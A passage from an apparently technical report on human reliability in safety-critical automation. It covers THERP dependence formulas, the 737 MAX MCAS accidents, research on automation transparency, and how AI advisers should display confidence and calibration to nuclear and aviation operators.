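Multiplying the probabilities, as in the feedwater example, is valid only if the operator's failures are independent of the machine's, which is the fifth premise of the safeguard argument. Suppose automation fails dangerously once in 100 years and the operator misses 1 percent of such failures. If the operator's failures and the machine's are independent, harm follows once in 10,000 years.

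THERP has formulas for a related problem, in which a person has just failed at one task and is about to attempt another. Under what the handbook calls high dependence, the chance of failing the second task is (1 + *P*)/2, where *P* is the chance of failing it independently. With *P* at 1 percent, this comes to 50.5 percent, and harm follows about once in 200 years. Swain and Guttmann's method deals with successive human tasks, so using the formula for a machine's failure followed by a person's is an analogy. It does give a sense of how much can depend on the assumption:

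| Dependence | Formula | Operator's miss rate | Harm about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 1% | 10,000 years |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 6% | 1,700 years |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | 15% | 660 years |
| High | (1 + *P*)/2 | 50.5% | 200 years |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 years |

Under high dependence, better training barely lowers the miss rate. Cutting *P* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces it only from 50.5 to 50.05 percent. Giving the operator a separate sensor would lower the miss rate by a factor of more than eight if it reduced the dependence from high to low.

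Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights in these formulas. It recommended revising them, but they report that analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park have begun estimating dependence from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator.

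Their estimates of dependence for eight example pairs of actions range from 20 to 100 percent, compared with 50 percent for THERP's high level. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which a student failed both actions. A pair with no such trial would have scored zero, so these examples probably lean towards high dependence. In a preliminary regression, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the interface. This fits the concern about an operator and a machine sharing a source of information, but the result comes from a single scenario.

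The NRC is aware of the problem. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) name dependence and errors of commission as key gaps in the available data. Errors of commission include the mistaken override at Three Mile Island.

### How aircraft certification treats the pilot

Aircraft manufacturers rate how bad each failure would be, usually without assigning pilots an error probability. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be. A "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion.

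In aviation, safety analyses credit the pilot through the severity rating given to a failure. If a manufacturer can assume that pilots will respond correctly, a failure that would otherwise destroy the aircraft may be rated only as major. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that FAA guidance allowed this, partly on condition that manufacturers design the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. The flight-test guidance assumed that a pilot who feels unusual forces on the controls "will take immediate action" to remove them. As early as 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

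When analysts give a reactor crew a failure probability of 0.01, the safety case includes a number that others can challenge. Analysts who assume a correct response when they rate severity in effect set the probability of operator failure to zero without stating it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the *stabiliser*, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

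The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a different version that Boeing had already built for the KC-46 military tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick, which did not stop MCAS on the MAX.

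#### The rating and what it allowed

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. According to the NTSB, it reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the aircraft changing its path or the control column getting heavier, and that they could hold the aircraft level with the column or the trim switches. If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a *runaway stabiliser* and follow a memorised procedure, which includes cutting power to the stabiliser motor with two cutout switches.

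The rating helped to justify the single sensor. By the first accident, the MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, so one bad sensor in that time amounts to about one failure per million sensor-hours. This is rare enough for a failure rated major but ten times too frequent for one rated hazardous. If Boeing had chosen the higher rating, it would probably have needed to compare both sensors instead of relying on the assumption about pilots.

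Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, as MCAS would. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have set off the *stick shaker*, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Engineers had discussed such readings and concluded at a meeting in June 2016 that no redesign was needed, partly because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the fault. On the accident flights, those reactions made the fault harder to diagnose.

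Boeing also had evidence that some pilots might respond too slowly. In simulator trials in 2012, one pilot dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, because some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, though this part draws on Boeing's own records. The trials involved a demanding turn, so they don't show that a ten-second delay would be fatal in ordinary flight.

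Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would deal with a runaway stabiliser within about four seconds, taking one second to recognise it and three to react. The House committee cites a panel of international regulators who found no studies to support the guidance on recognition and reaction times. In FAA test guidance, three seconds is the minimum time that a test pilot should wait before correcting a failure in climb, cruise or descent. That minimum is weak evidence of how long an airline crew will take when several warnings go off at once.

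#### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar for Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker started at lift-off and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain responded within about three seconds, but the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who told them the aircraft was diving. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, turned it back on, and cut it again when the problem returned. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming the aircraft by hand.

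The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the runaway stabiliser. Mechanics worked on the reported problems and returned the aircraft to service with the same faulty sensor. The crew had been an effective safeguard, but the next crew did not receive the most useful information about the fault.

Lion Air flight 610 took off the next morning and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. MCAS went on to push the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo each movement. The pull needed on the column passed 100 pounds, well above the 75 pounds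 that certification rules allow. Neither pilot began the runaway stabiliser procedure. The captain had called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which was a reasonable response to the alerts.

Boeing had not told most MAX pilots that MCAS existed. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual with a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructions for pilots to set the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

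On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, about 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the captain only partly undid the first movement. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them. Boeing had counted on this response, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, they seem to have restored power to the stabiliser motor and briefly trimmed the nose up. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed it down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

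The Lion Air captains pulled on the column about as quickly as Boeing had assumed pilots would react, but the crews either took minutes to work out which procedure applied or never did. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to assess all the alerts a failure could produce, and that it develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

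These flights also show how dependence can arise. One sensor both triggered MCAS and produced the false warnings that hid it, so the pilots were least reliable when they had to intervene. Two of the three crews lost their aircraft. If each crew independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, the probability of two or more losses in three flights would be about 1 in 3,400. With the 50.5 percent from the high-dependence formula, it would be about 1 in 2. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they are very hard to reconcile with 1 percent.

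### How well the predictions hold up in simulators

The largest test of human reliability methods took place at Halden, where 14 licensed crews handled simulated steam generator leaks and losses of feedwater. More than a dozen teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results. Their estimates of the error probability for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. In a later American study, several teams used each method, and analysts using the same method also disagreed substantially, so an error probability of 0.01 partly reflects who did the analysis.

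Simulator trials are better for finding errors in an estimate than for confirming it. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Confirming a failure probability of 0.001 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, far more than any laboratory can run with licensed crews. Simulators can also show which step of a task crews find hard, which may help a designer more than a precise probability would.

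### New reactors and AI advisers

These estimates are harder to make for small modular reactors. One developer, NuScale, has proposed that a crew of three run up to 12 reactors, and no plant has the operating history needed to estimate how often such a crew would fail. In *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie (2026) expect the first analyses to be highly uncertain. Nobody has settled how much uncertainty is acceptable, but designs that stay safe without pumps or power can offset some of it, and a regulator may license a reactor whose safety case does not rely on operators.

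The errors that matter may also change. As operators do less, they will have fewer chances to make mistakes at the controls, but also fewer chances to compensate for *latent errors*, mistakes in design or maintenance that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. A technician who leaves a valve in the wrong position could disable a passive cooling system that no one in the control room is watching closely. The Swedish report therefore recommends that analysts pay more attention to maintenance and field work.

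Bye thinks that most modern human reliability methods, which start from the person's role, will still work for AI. However, the probabilities may not carry over. Bye also asks whether analysts can still assume that people can intervene after long periods of only monitoring.

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could randomly mix bad advice with good so that operators have to stay involved. Analysts could then measure the miss rate for this kind of advice by counting how often crews accepted the planted errors. That rate would probably be too optimistic, because operators who know that errors are coming will check more carefully than those who have seen hundreds of correct answers in a row.

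Bye contrasts 94 percent accuracy for AI with about one failure in a million for nuclear control. If both figures refer to single decisions, a crew that caught an optimistic 99 percent of the AI's errors would still let through 600 per million decisions. To reach one in a million, the crew could miss only one error in 60,000, a stricter standard than the THERP curve's estimate for a crew with a full hour to make a diagnosis. If the AI also supplied the information the crew used to check it, and the high-dependence formula applied, about 3 percent of all its decisions would be uncorrected errors. Most of the protection would then have to come from safety systems that depend on neither the AI nor the crew.

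## Transparency: showing what the automation is doing and why

How often operators fail depends partly on what their displays show them. Pilots of the 737 MAX could see the trim wheel turning, but nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. An interface is *transparent* if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Designers hope transparency will help operators notice and understand faults and recognise wrong advice.

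### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses, which Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish as *seeing into* and *seeing through* automation in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*. Operators see into automation when the interface shows them its goals, logic and actions. They see through it when it works so smoothly that they seem to be acting directly on the process. For example, someone steering a robot arm from another room may think only about the object it is gripping. Research on operators mostly uses the seeing-into sense.

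Automation is sometimes better hidden. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of traction and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers don't need to follow its logic. Boeing treated MCAS similarly. According to Skraaning and colleagues, the company considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, then merged it with the warning for the speed trim system.

Skraaning and colleagues say that Boeing wrongly assumed MCAS was fail-safe. But Boeing's safety assessment also counted on pilots to stop a false activation, so the company hid from pilots a system it expected them to correct. Hiding automation makes sense only if nobody has to intervene when it fails. MCAS might have met that condition if it had acted only when several sensors agreed.

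### Three levels of information

The best-known model of what to show comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide the information into three levels. Suppose a controller keeps a tank 60 percent full by adjusting an inlet valve, and the tank develops a slowly growing leak:

| Level | Content | What the display might show |
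|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and action | Target 60%, level 60%, valve 72% open and opening by 2 points a minute |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Opening because the level keeps dropping below target, although flow through the outlet has not changed |
| 3 | Projected outcome | Valve fully open in 14 minutes, after which the level will fall |

An ordinary level gauge would read 60 percent throughout, because the controller compensates for the leak. The level 1 information gives an attentive operator a clue. Level 2 rules out the most innocent explanation, that more water is leaving through the outlet. Level 3 shows how long the operator has to act, and Chen and colleagues also place information about uncertainty at this level.

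The levels follow Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which each level builds on the one before. But Chen and colleagues think an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, because a good display should make operators trust unreliable automation less.

Early tests suggest that showing operators the automation's reasons helps more than adding further detail. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five studies. In one, a software agent recommended one of two plans for unmanned vehicles, and participants chose between them. When the display showed the agent's reasons, participants correctly accepted its recommendation 87 percent of the time, 11 percentage points more than without them. Adding uncertainty information raised this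 only to 89 percent.

In another of the studies, an agent recommended route changes for a convoy. Participants made slightly better decisions when the recommendation came with a reason, such as dense fog. Also telling them when the agent had received the fog report did not improve their decisions further and seemed to create ambiguity, perhaps because they did not know how quickly the fog would clear.

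Skraaning and colleagues think it is too early to call the three-level model validated. Experimenters have put the same kind of information at different levels, so "level 2" displays may differ between studies. Effects on situation awareness have been small or absent.

### Showing the process instead of the controller

*Ecological interface design* shows the process and its physical limits directly. Designers work out which physical relationships govern the plant, then draw them as shapes that operators can read at a glance. For the leaking tank, the main relationship is conservation of mass:

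rate of change of mass in the tank = inflow − outflow

Suppose 50 kilograms of water enter the tank each second, 45 leave through the outlet and the level is steady. Five kilograms a second are unaccounted for. A display could draw the two flows as bars joined by a line, which should be horizontal whenever the level is steady. A sloping line would reveal a leak even if nobody had foreseen it or designed an alarm for it, and the operator would not need to know how the controller works. A faulty flow meter would produce the same slope, so the operator could not always identify the cause from the display.

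*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested such displays with six licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a boiling water reactor. The study compared ecological displays for the turbine side of the plant with a computerised version of the original panels and an improved version of those panels. Each crew handled three scenarios that plant procedures covered and three that the procedures did not. An expert scored the turbine operators against solutions experts had written in advance.

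The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in scenarios without a procedure, and only before the first alarm. Operators then have neither a procedure nor an alarm to rely on, so this is when operators, as the safeguard, most need help. After the alarms began, the displays made little difference, although the theory predicted that they would also help operators solve unfamiliar problems.

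The result is tentative because the study included only six turbine operators. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for workload, which operators had rated partly by how vague or ambiguous the displays were, so the adjustment may have removed or distorted some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

### Halden's transparency experiments

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope reactor simulators. In two of them, the displays showed the activity of automation that works on individual components:

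- **Interlocks** block certain actions when they would be unsafe.
- **Controllers** regulate values such as temperature and pressure.
- **Limitations** keep the plant within its operating range.
- **Protections** keep it within its safety limits.
- **Programs** switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that showing the automation's activity improved crews' performance. They are probably referring to the two experiments that Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002) describe in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*. Crews faced two types of automation malfunction. One interface presented the automation's activity through graphics and verbal messages, while the other left crews to infer it. The choice of interface had a clear effect on the joint performance of crews and automation only in the later experiment.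 The earlier one revealed problems with the design. If these are the same experiments, the benefit depended on how well the designers presented the information.

Transparency did not bring the same benefits in the remaining experiment, where automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. The experiment appears to be Halden's 2009 study of automated reactor start-up. Jamieson described the automation in slides included in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011). One display showed the start-up procedure as a set of sectors, and another showed current and planned activities. If the automation met a problem, such as a fault in the turbine's seal steam, it paused and held the plant steady until an operator pressed "Continue".

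Operators liked the displays, which gave them a good overview, helped them predict what would happen, and increased their trust. Overall performance was about the same with and without the plant automation, but crews were worse at detecting problems with it. It is unclear whether the automation or its displays caused this.

Skraaning and colleagues say that transparency in the 2009 experiment overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. That would explain the poorer detection, but so would higher trust, if it made crews complacent and they watched the plant less. Eye tracking could help separate the two explanations. Overloaded operators would probably spend a lot of time looking at the automation's displays, while complacent ones would spend little time looking at any display. The distinction matters because removing information would help an overloaded crew but might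 not help a complacent one.

The displays may also have left out the information crews most needed. Operators said the automation's strategy was unclear when it paused, which is when they had to step in. If the displays did omit this information, the experiment shows that these particular displays were inadequate, and transparency might still help with procedure automation.

Another possibility is that transparency had less to reveal, because automation that pauses already alerts the crew to a problem, whereas a controller that silently compensates for a leak does not. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, which makes any effect of transparency harder to isolate.

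### Why the reviews disagree

The experimental evidence is mixed. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, identified 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Many were not comparable because their displays added different amounts and types of information, but one analysis pooled ten that were. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, that analysis does not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average.

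This does not show that transparency has no effect. Rajabiyazdi used a *random-effects model*, which assumes that the true effect varies between studies. Suppose the average benefit across ten studies is 0.3 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.2, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the average benefit could be zero. The likely range for one new system is much wider, roughly −0.9 to 1.5. From these results, a designer could not tell whether a particular display would help a lot or do serious harm.

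Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) are much more positive in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, they found a large benefit to accuracy, a medium benefit to speed, and better situation awareness. Their analysis covered 81 studies, by Rajabiyazdi's count, and included both automation failures and normal operation.

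Sargent and colleagues pooled studies that showed operators the raw data behind a recommendation, gave them the automation's confidence ratings, or taught them how its algorithms work. Raw data can let an operator check the advice, while a confidence rating only helps them decide how far to rely on it. An average across all these methods may therefore be accurate but a poor estimate of the effect of any one of them. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis compared more similar experiments, but was left with only ten and had not yet assessed their quality or the risk of publication bias.

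The tasks and participants also matter. Choosing between two vehicle plans, with all the relevant facts on one screen, is much easier to support than running a reactor. Only one of the ten experiments that Rajabiyazdi pooled had highly skilled participants. Neither review is therefore enough to determine what would help a licensed crew, and the Halden experiments suggest that this depends on the automation.

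An experiment's result can also depend on whether the automation ever fails. Suppose a display makes operators more willing to accept yes-or-no advice, whether right or wrong, and their acceptance rate rises from 80 to 95 percent. If the advice is always right, their accuracy also rises from 80 to 95 percent. If the advice is right 90 percent of the time, their accuracy rises from 74 to 86 percent, but they catch only 5 percent of the wrong advice instead of 20 percent. Judged by accuracy, the display would look successful in both experiments, even though it made the operators a worse safeguard.

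This result seems to be unusual. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency typically helps people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. But some studies found no benefit, and in one, people became less accurate because they agreed with the automation too readily. Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, which is welcome only if they can still tell when it is wrong.

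The disagreement partly follows the one over the lumberjack effect. Wickens co-wrote the favourable meta-analysis, and Jamieson was one of Rajabiyazdi's mentors.

### The cost of showing more

Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, because operators have more to read. The studies that Bhaskara reviewed found little sign of this in workload ratings or response times, but their participants supervised only a few vehicles or a single convoy. In a plant with 200 automatic devices that each displayed three lines of text, an operator who took two seconds per line would need 20 minutes to read everything once.

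Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people any mental work if they have to know everything it is doing. Miller proposes that what the automation reports should depend on what the operator has delegated to it. An operator who has told a controller to keep a tank 60 percent full does not need to hear about every valve movement, but does need to know if the valve will soon be fully open.

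Designers could also let operators choose how much information the automation shows. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but letting them choose the level was no better than a fixed setting. An operator may not know which information is missing until after a mistake.

### When an AI model explains itself

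AI developers can build a model that people can follow directly, such as a short set of decision rules, or they can explain an opaque model after the fact, for example by building a simpler model that imitates it. But a simple model that agrees with the original in 95 percent of cases may differ from it in unusual cases, where operators often most need an explanation.

Even a model designed to be understandable may not help its users. Rajabiyazdi asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with advice from a machine-learning model. The displays showed how much each measurement had contributed to the advice, the decision rules behind it, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that presenting a rationale improved the students' performance, trust, reliance or workload. The sample was small and the students were not maintenance professionals,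 but the result is a reason not to assume that a correct explanation will help.

A language model can write an explanation for almost any recommendation, but nothing in how it generates text guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the recommendation. If it doesn't, the explanation isn't transparent in Chen and colleagues' sense, because their second level of transparency requires the agent's actual reasoning.

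An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it points to evidence that the operator can check, but a successful check may give false assurance. Suppose a model recommends closing a valve and gives falling line pressure as the reason, when it is really responding to a faulty temperature sensor. The operator confirms on the gauge that the pressure is falling and closes the valve. The explanation was correct about the pressure but not about why the model made the recommendation, and it drew the operator's attention away from the faulty sensor.

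Engineers can test for this by giving the model the same case with the pressure held steady. If it still recommends closing the valve, falling pressure was not necessary for its decision. One such result is only weak evidence that the model's explanations are unreliable, because falling pressure and another factor may each have been enough to produce the recommendation. A pattern across many cases would show that they are unreliable. Operators cannot run these tests during an emergency, so developers would have to run them beforehand.

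Skraaning and colleagues suggest that operators of future plants might settle for a simplified rationale that lets them justify and trust the decisions of opaque automation. This is reasonable if the rationale also helps them recognise wrong decisions. If it only makes them more comfortable with the automation, it will increase automation bias.

### Design principles

The evidence best supports showing operators what component-level automation is doing when its activity could hide a fault, as in the leaking tank, or change how the plant responds. If operators will never have to correct the automation, designers can leave its activity off the display and record it for investigators instead.

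Operators should also be able to see the physical process separately from the automation's account of it, preferably through different sensors. This advice rests partly on the small ecological display experiment and partly on the problem of common causes. If an AI's recommendation and its explanation both rely on the same bad reading, a fuller explanation will not reveal the mistake.

Advice should come with a short reason, since Bhaskara's review found that this had the clearest benefit. Automation that pauses or prompts the operator for help should show what stopped it and what it will do when told to continue. Operators' complaints about the 2009 displays suggest that designers can provide plenty of information and still omit what operators need.

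Skraaning and colleagues know of no substitute for testing these designs in realistic conditions. The tests should use trained crews and include cases in which the automation is wrong, scored separately from the rest. Otherwise, a display that leads operators to accept everything the automation does could pass.

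## Showing confidence and uncertainty

A crew that receives many recommendations cannot check them all with equal care. A machine could help by showing how likely each one is to be wrong, and the three-level model of transparency includes this information in its top level. Designers usually call this figure the machine's *confidence*, but it is only a software estimate, which can be wrong just as the recommendations can.

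### What the figure can mean

Suppose the water level in a reactor's steam generator is falling and an AI adviser suggests a cause. Its display could show uncertainty in four forms:

| Form | What the display might show | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | Pump fault 80%, pipe leak 15%, faulty sensor 5% | The estimated chance of each cause |
| Interval | Low-level shutdown in 5 to 40 minutes (90% interval) | A range that should contain the true value nine times in ten |
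| Prediction set | Pump fault or pipe leak (95% coverage) | A list that should include the right answer 19 times in 20 |
| Unfamiliar-input warning | Readings unlike the training data | The other figures may not apply |

Class probabilities add up to 100 percent across the causes that the developers included. If the real cause is a valve that nobody listed, the model still divides the 100 percent among the wrong causes. For planning, a time interval is more useful than a single estimate, because a crew that may have only five minutes should prepare for five, even if the most likely time is 20 minutes.

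Developers can build a prediction set from class probabilities with a method called *conformal prediction*. They take, for example, 999 cases that the model was not trained on and whose true causes they know. For each case, they record the probability the model gave to the true cause. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 950th. If it is 10 percent, the display lists every cause with a probability of at least 10 percent, which here means the pump and the leak but not the sensor.

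The list will contain the right cause at least 95 percent of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are poor, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. A poor model produces longer lists, and a list of six causes may include the right one but gives the crew little help in choosing a response.

A warning about unfamiliar input would be more useful if the cause were the unlisted valve. Software can generate this warning by measuring how far the current readings are from the nearest examples in the training data. But readings can be unusual for harmless reasons, such as a new pump that runs slightly hotter. A model can also be wrong about familiar readings. If dangerous cases are rare, most of these warnings will be false.

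Another approach is to train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for people who classify ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect. It learns to imitate experts' decisions and estimates its own reliability from features of the situation. The team has so far tested 35 people working without the AI, as a baseline for later experiments.

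A language model can state its confidence in an answer, but that statement is generated text and may not match any probability the model calculates. Developers can instead ask the model the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. But agreement only measures consistency, and a model that has misread a gauge may give the same wrong diagnosis every time. Developers have to compare either figure with how often the model is right before operators can rely on it.

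### Calibration

A machine's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the machine's accuracy. For example, 80 percent of the recommendations it makes with 80 percent confidence should be right. An operator's trust is also called calibrated if the operator relies on the machine as much as its reliability warrants.

To measure a machine's calibration, developers group past recommendations by stated confidence and count how many were right. The results for 1,000 recommendations might look like this:

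| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 234 | 78% | 2 points |
| 95% | 600 | 528 | 88% | 7 points |

A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap weighted by the number of recommendations. Here it is (100 × 2 + 300 × 2 + 600 × 7) / 1,000, or 5 points. This average understates the 7-point gap in the last row. Operators are most likely to accept advice marked 95 percent, and that advice is wrong 12 percent of the time, more than twice the stated 5 percent.

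Good calibration alone does not make a display useful. This system is right 820 times out of 1,000, so a display that always showed 82 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help operators tell good advice from bad.

Calibration can also fail in rare conditions without showing in the overall figures. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, each with 95 percent confidence. It is right in 9,455 of 9,900 routine cases but in only 45 of 100 plant disturbances. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent, so the table would show no gap between confidence and accuracy. Yet in a disturbance, when the crew most needs help, advice marked 95 percent would be wrong more often than right. Prediction sets have the same weakness, because their guarantee holds only on average over all cases.

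Developers could make a separate table for disturbances, but they may have very few examples. On 20 examples, a system with a true accuracy of 90 percent would have a nearly 40 percent chance of getting at least 19 right. A result of 19 out of 20 therefore cannot confirm that 95 percent confidence in the system is justified.

A faulty sensor can make both the advice and the confidence figure wrong. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a radio altimeter gave a false height. A model that calculated its confidence from that reading alone could have displayed high confidence that the aircraft was about to touch down.

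Calibration can also change over time. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to adjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates. A display can help them do that only if developers keep checking its confidence figure after the system enters service.

### When to override

Even a perfectly calibrated figure does not tell an operator whether to override, because that also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an automated action is right with probability *p*. Letting a wrong action stand costs *A*, and overriding a right one costs *B*. The expected costs are:

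let the action stand: (1 − *p*) × *A*

override it: *p* × *B*

Overriding costs less when *p* × *B* < (1 − *p*) × *A*, which rearranges to:

*p* < *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If the loss from letting a wrong action stand (*A*) is 100 and the loss from overriding a correct one (*B*) is 1, the confidence threshold for letting an action stand is 100/101, or about 99 percent. A display of "95% confident" is then a reason to override, because letting the action stand has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5, while overriding it has an expected loss of 0.95.

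| Cost of letting a wrong action stand, compared with overriding a right one | Override below |
|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 9% |
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 91% |
| 100 times as much | 99% |
| 1,000 times as much | 99.9% |

An AI's proposal to cut back emergency cooling would belong near the bottom of this table, because refusing it needlessly would usually do far less harm than damaging the core. If the AI's confidence in an action in that row rarely reaches 99.9 percent, the operator should override the action almost every time, and designers should not automate it.

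The rule assumes that overriding a wrong action prevents all the harm. If an override works only with probability *s*, the threshold falls to *sA* / (*sA* + *B*). With the original values of *A* and *B* and a 10 percent chance of success, the threshold is about 91 percent, so the operator should let an action with a confidence of 95 percent stand. A pilot with no better plan than the automation's may be in this position.

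The rule also leaves out the operator's own evidence. A confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1 that the action is right. Suppose the operator checks a separate gauge whose reading is ten times more likely if the action is right than if it is wrong. The odds rise to 190 to 1, or 99.5 percent, and the operator should now let the action stand. If the reading is instead ten times more likely when the action is wrong, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, or about 66 percent.

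A quick check can therefore be better than an immediate override when there is time. The calculation works only if the gauge provides new information. If the AI has already used that reading, the operator would be counting it twice.

Operators may also misjudge their own evidence. In the baseline study by Schulze and colleagues, participants answered true-or-false questions about each scenario and rated how sure they were. They answered only 57 to 67 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the scenario, and were overconfident on average in every scenario. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, note that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so the person and the alarm together distinguish real events from false ones less well than the alarm alone. They suggest that overconfidence, a lack of trust in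 the alarm, or both could be responsible.

No crew will do this arithmetic during an emergency. Designers and plant staff can set thresholds beforehand for the actions that matter most, but they need a defensible estimate of the consequences. They also need a confidence figure precise enough to distinguish 95 percent from 99 percent, and calibration for rare cases is seldom that precise.

### An icing aid in the cockpit

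The best aviation evidence on displayed confidence concerns ice, which can stall either an aircraft's wing or its tail. Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences* explains that a pilot recovers from a wing stall by pushing the controls forward and from a tail stall by pulling them back hard. Very few aircraft are susceptible to tail stalls, but on those that are, an aid that identifies the wrong kind of icing could lead the pilot to do the opposite of what is needed.

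Most icing sensors in use around 2002 detected ice but not its effect on the aircraft, according to Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing a "smart icing system" to estimate that effect. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* tested how pilots would use such a system. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display*, which showed the icing condition, and nine had a *command display*, which told them how to respond.

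Pilots handled the ice better when they had accurate information from either a status or a command display. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays. A pilot with a status display still has to choose the response, which may provide another chance to notice an inconsistency.

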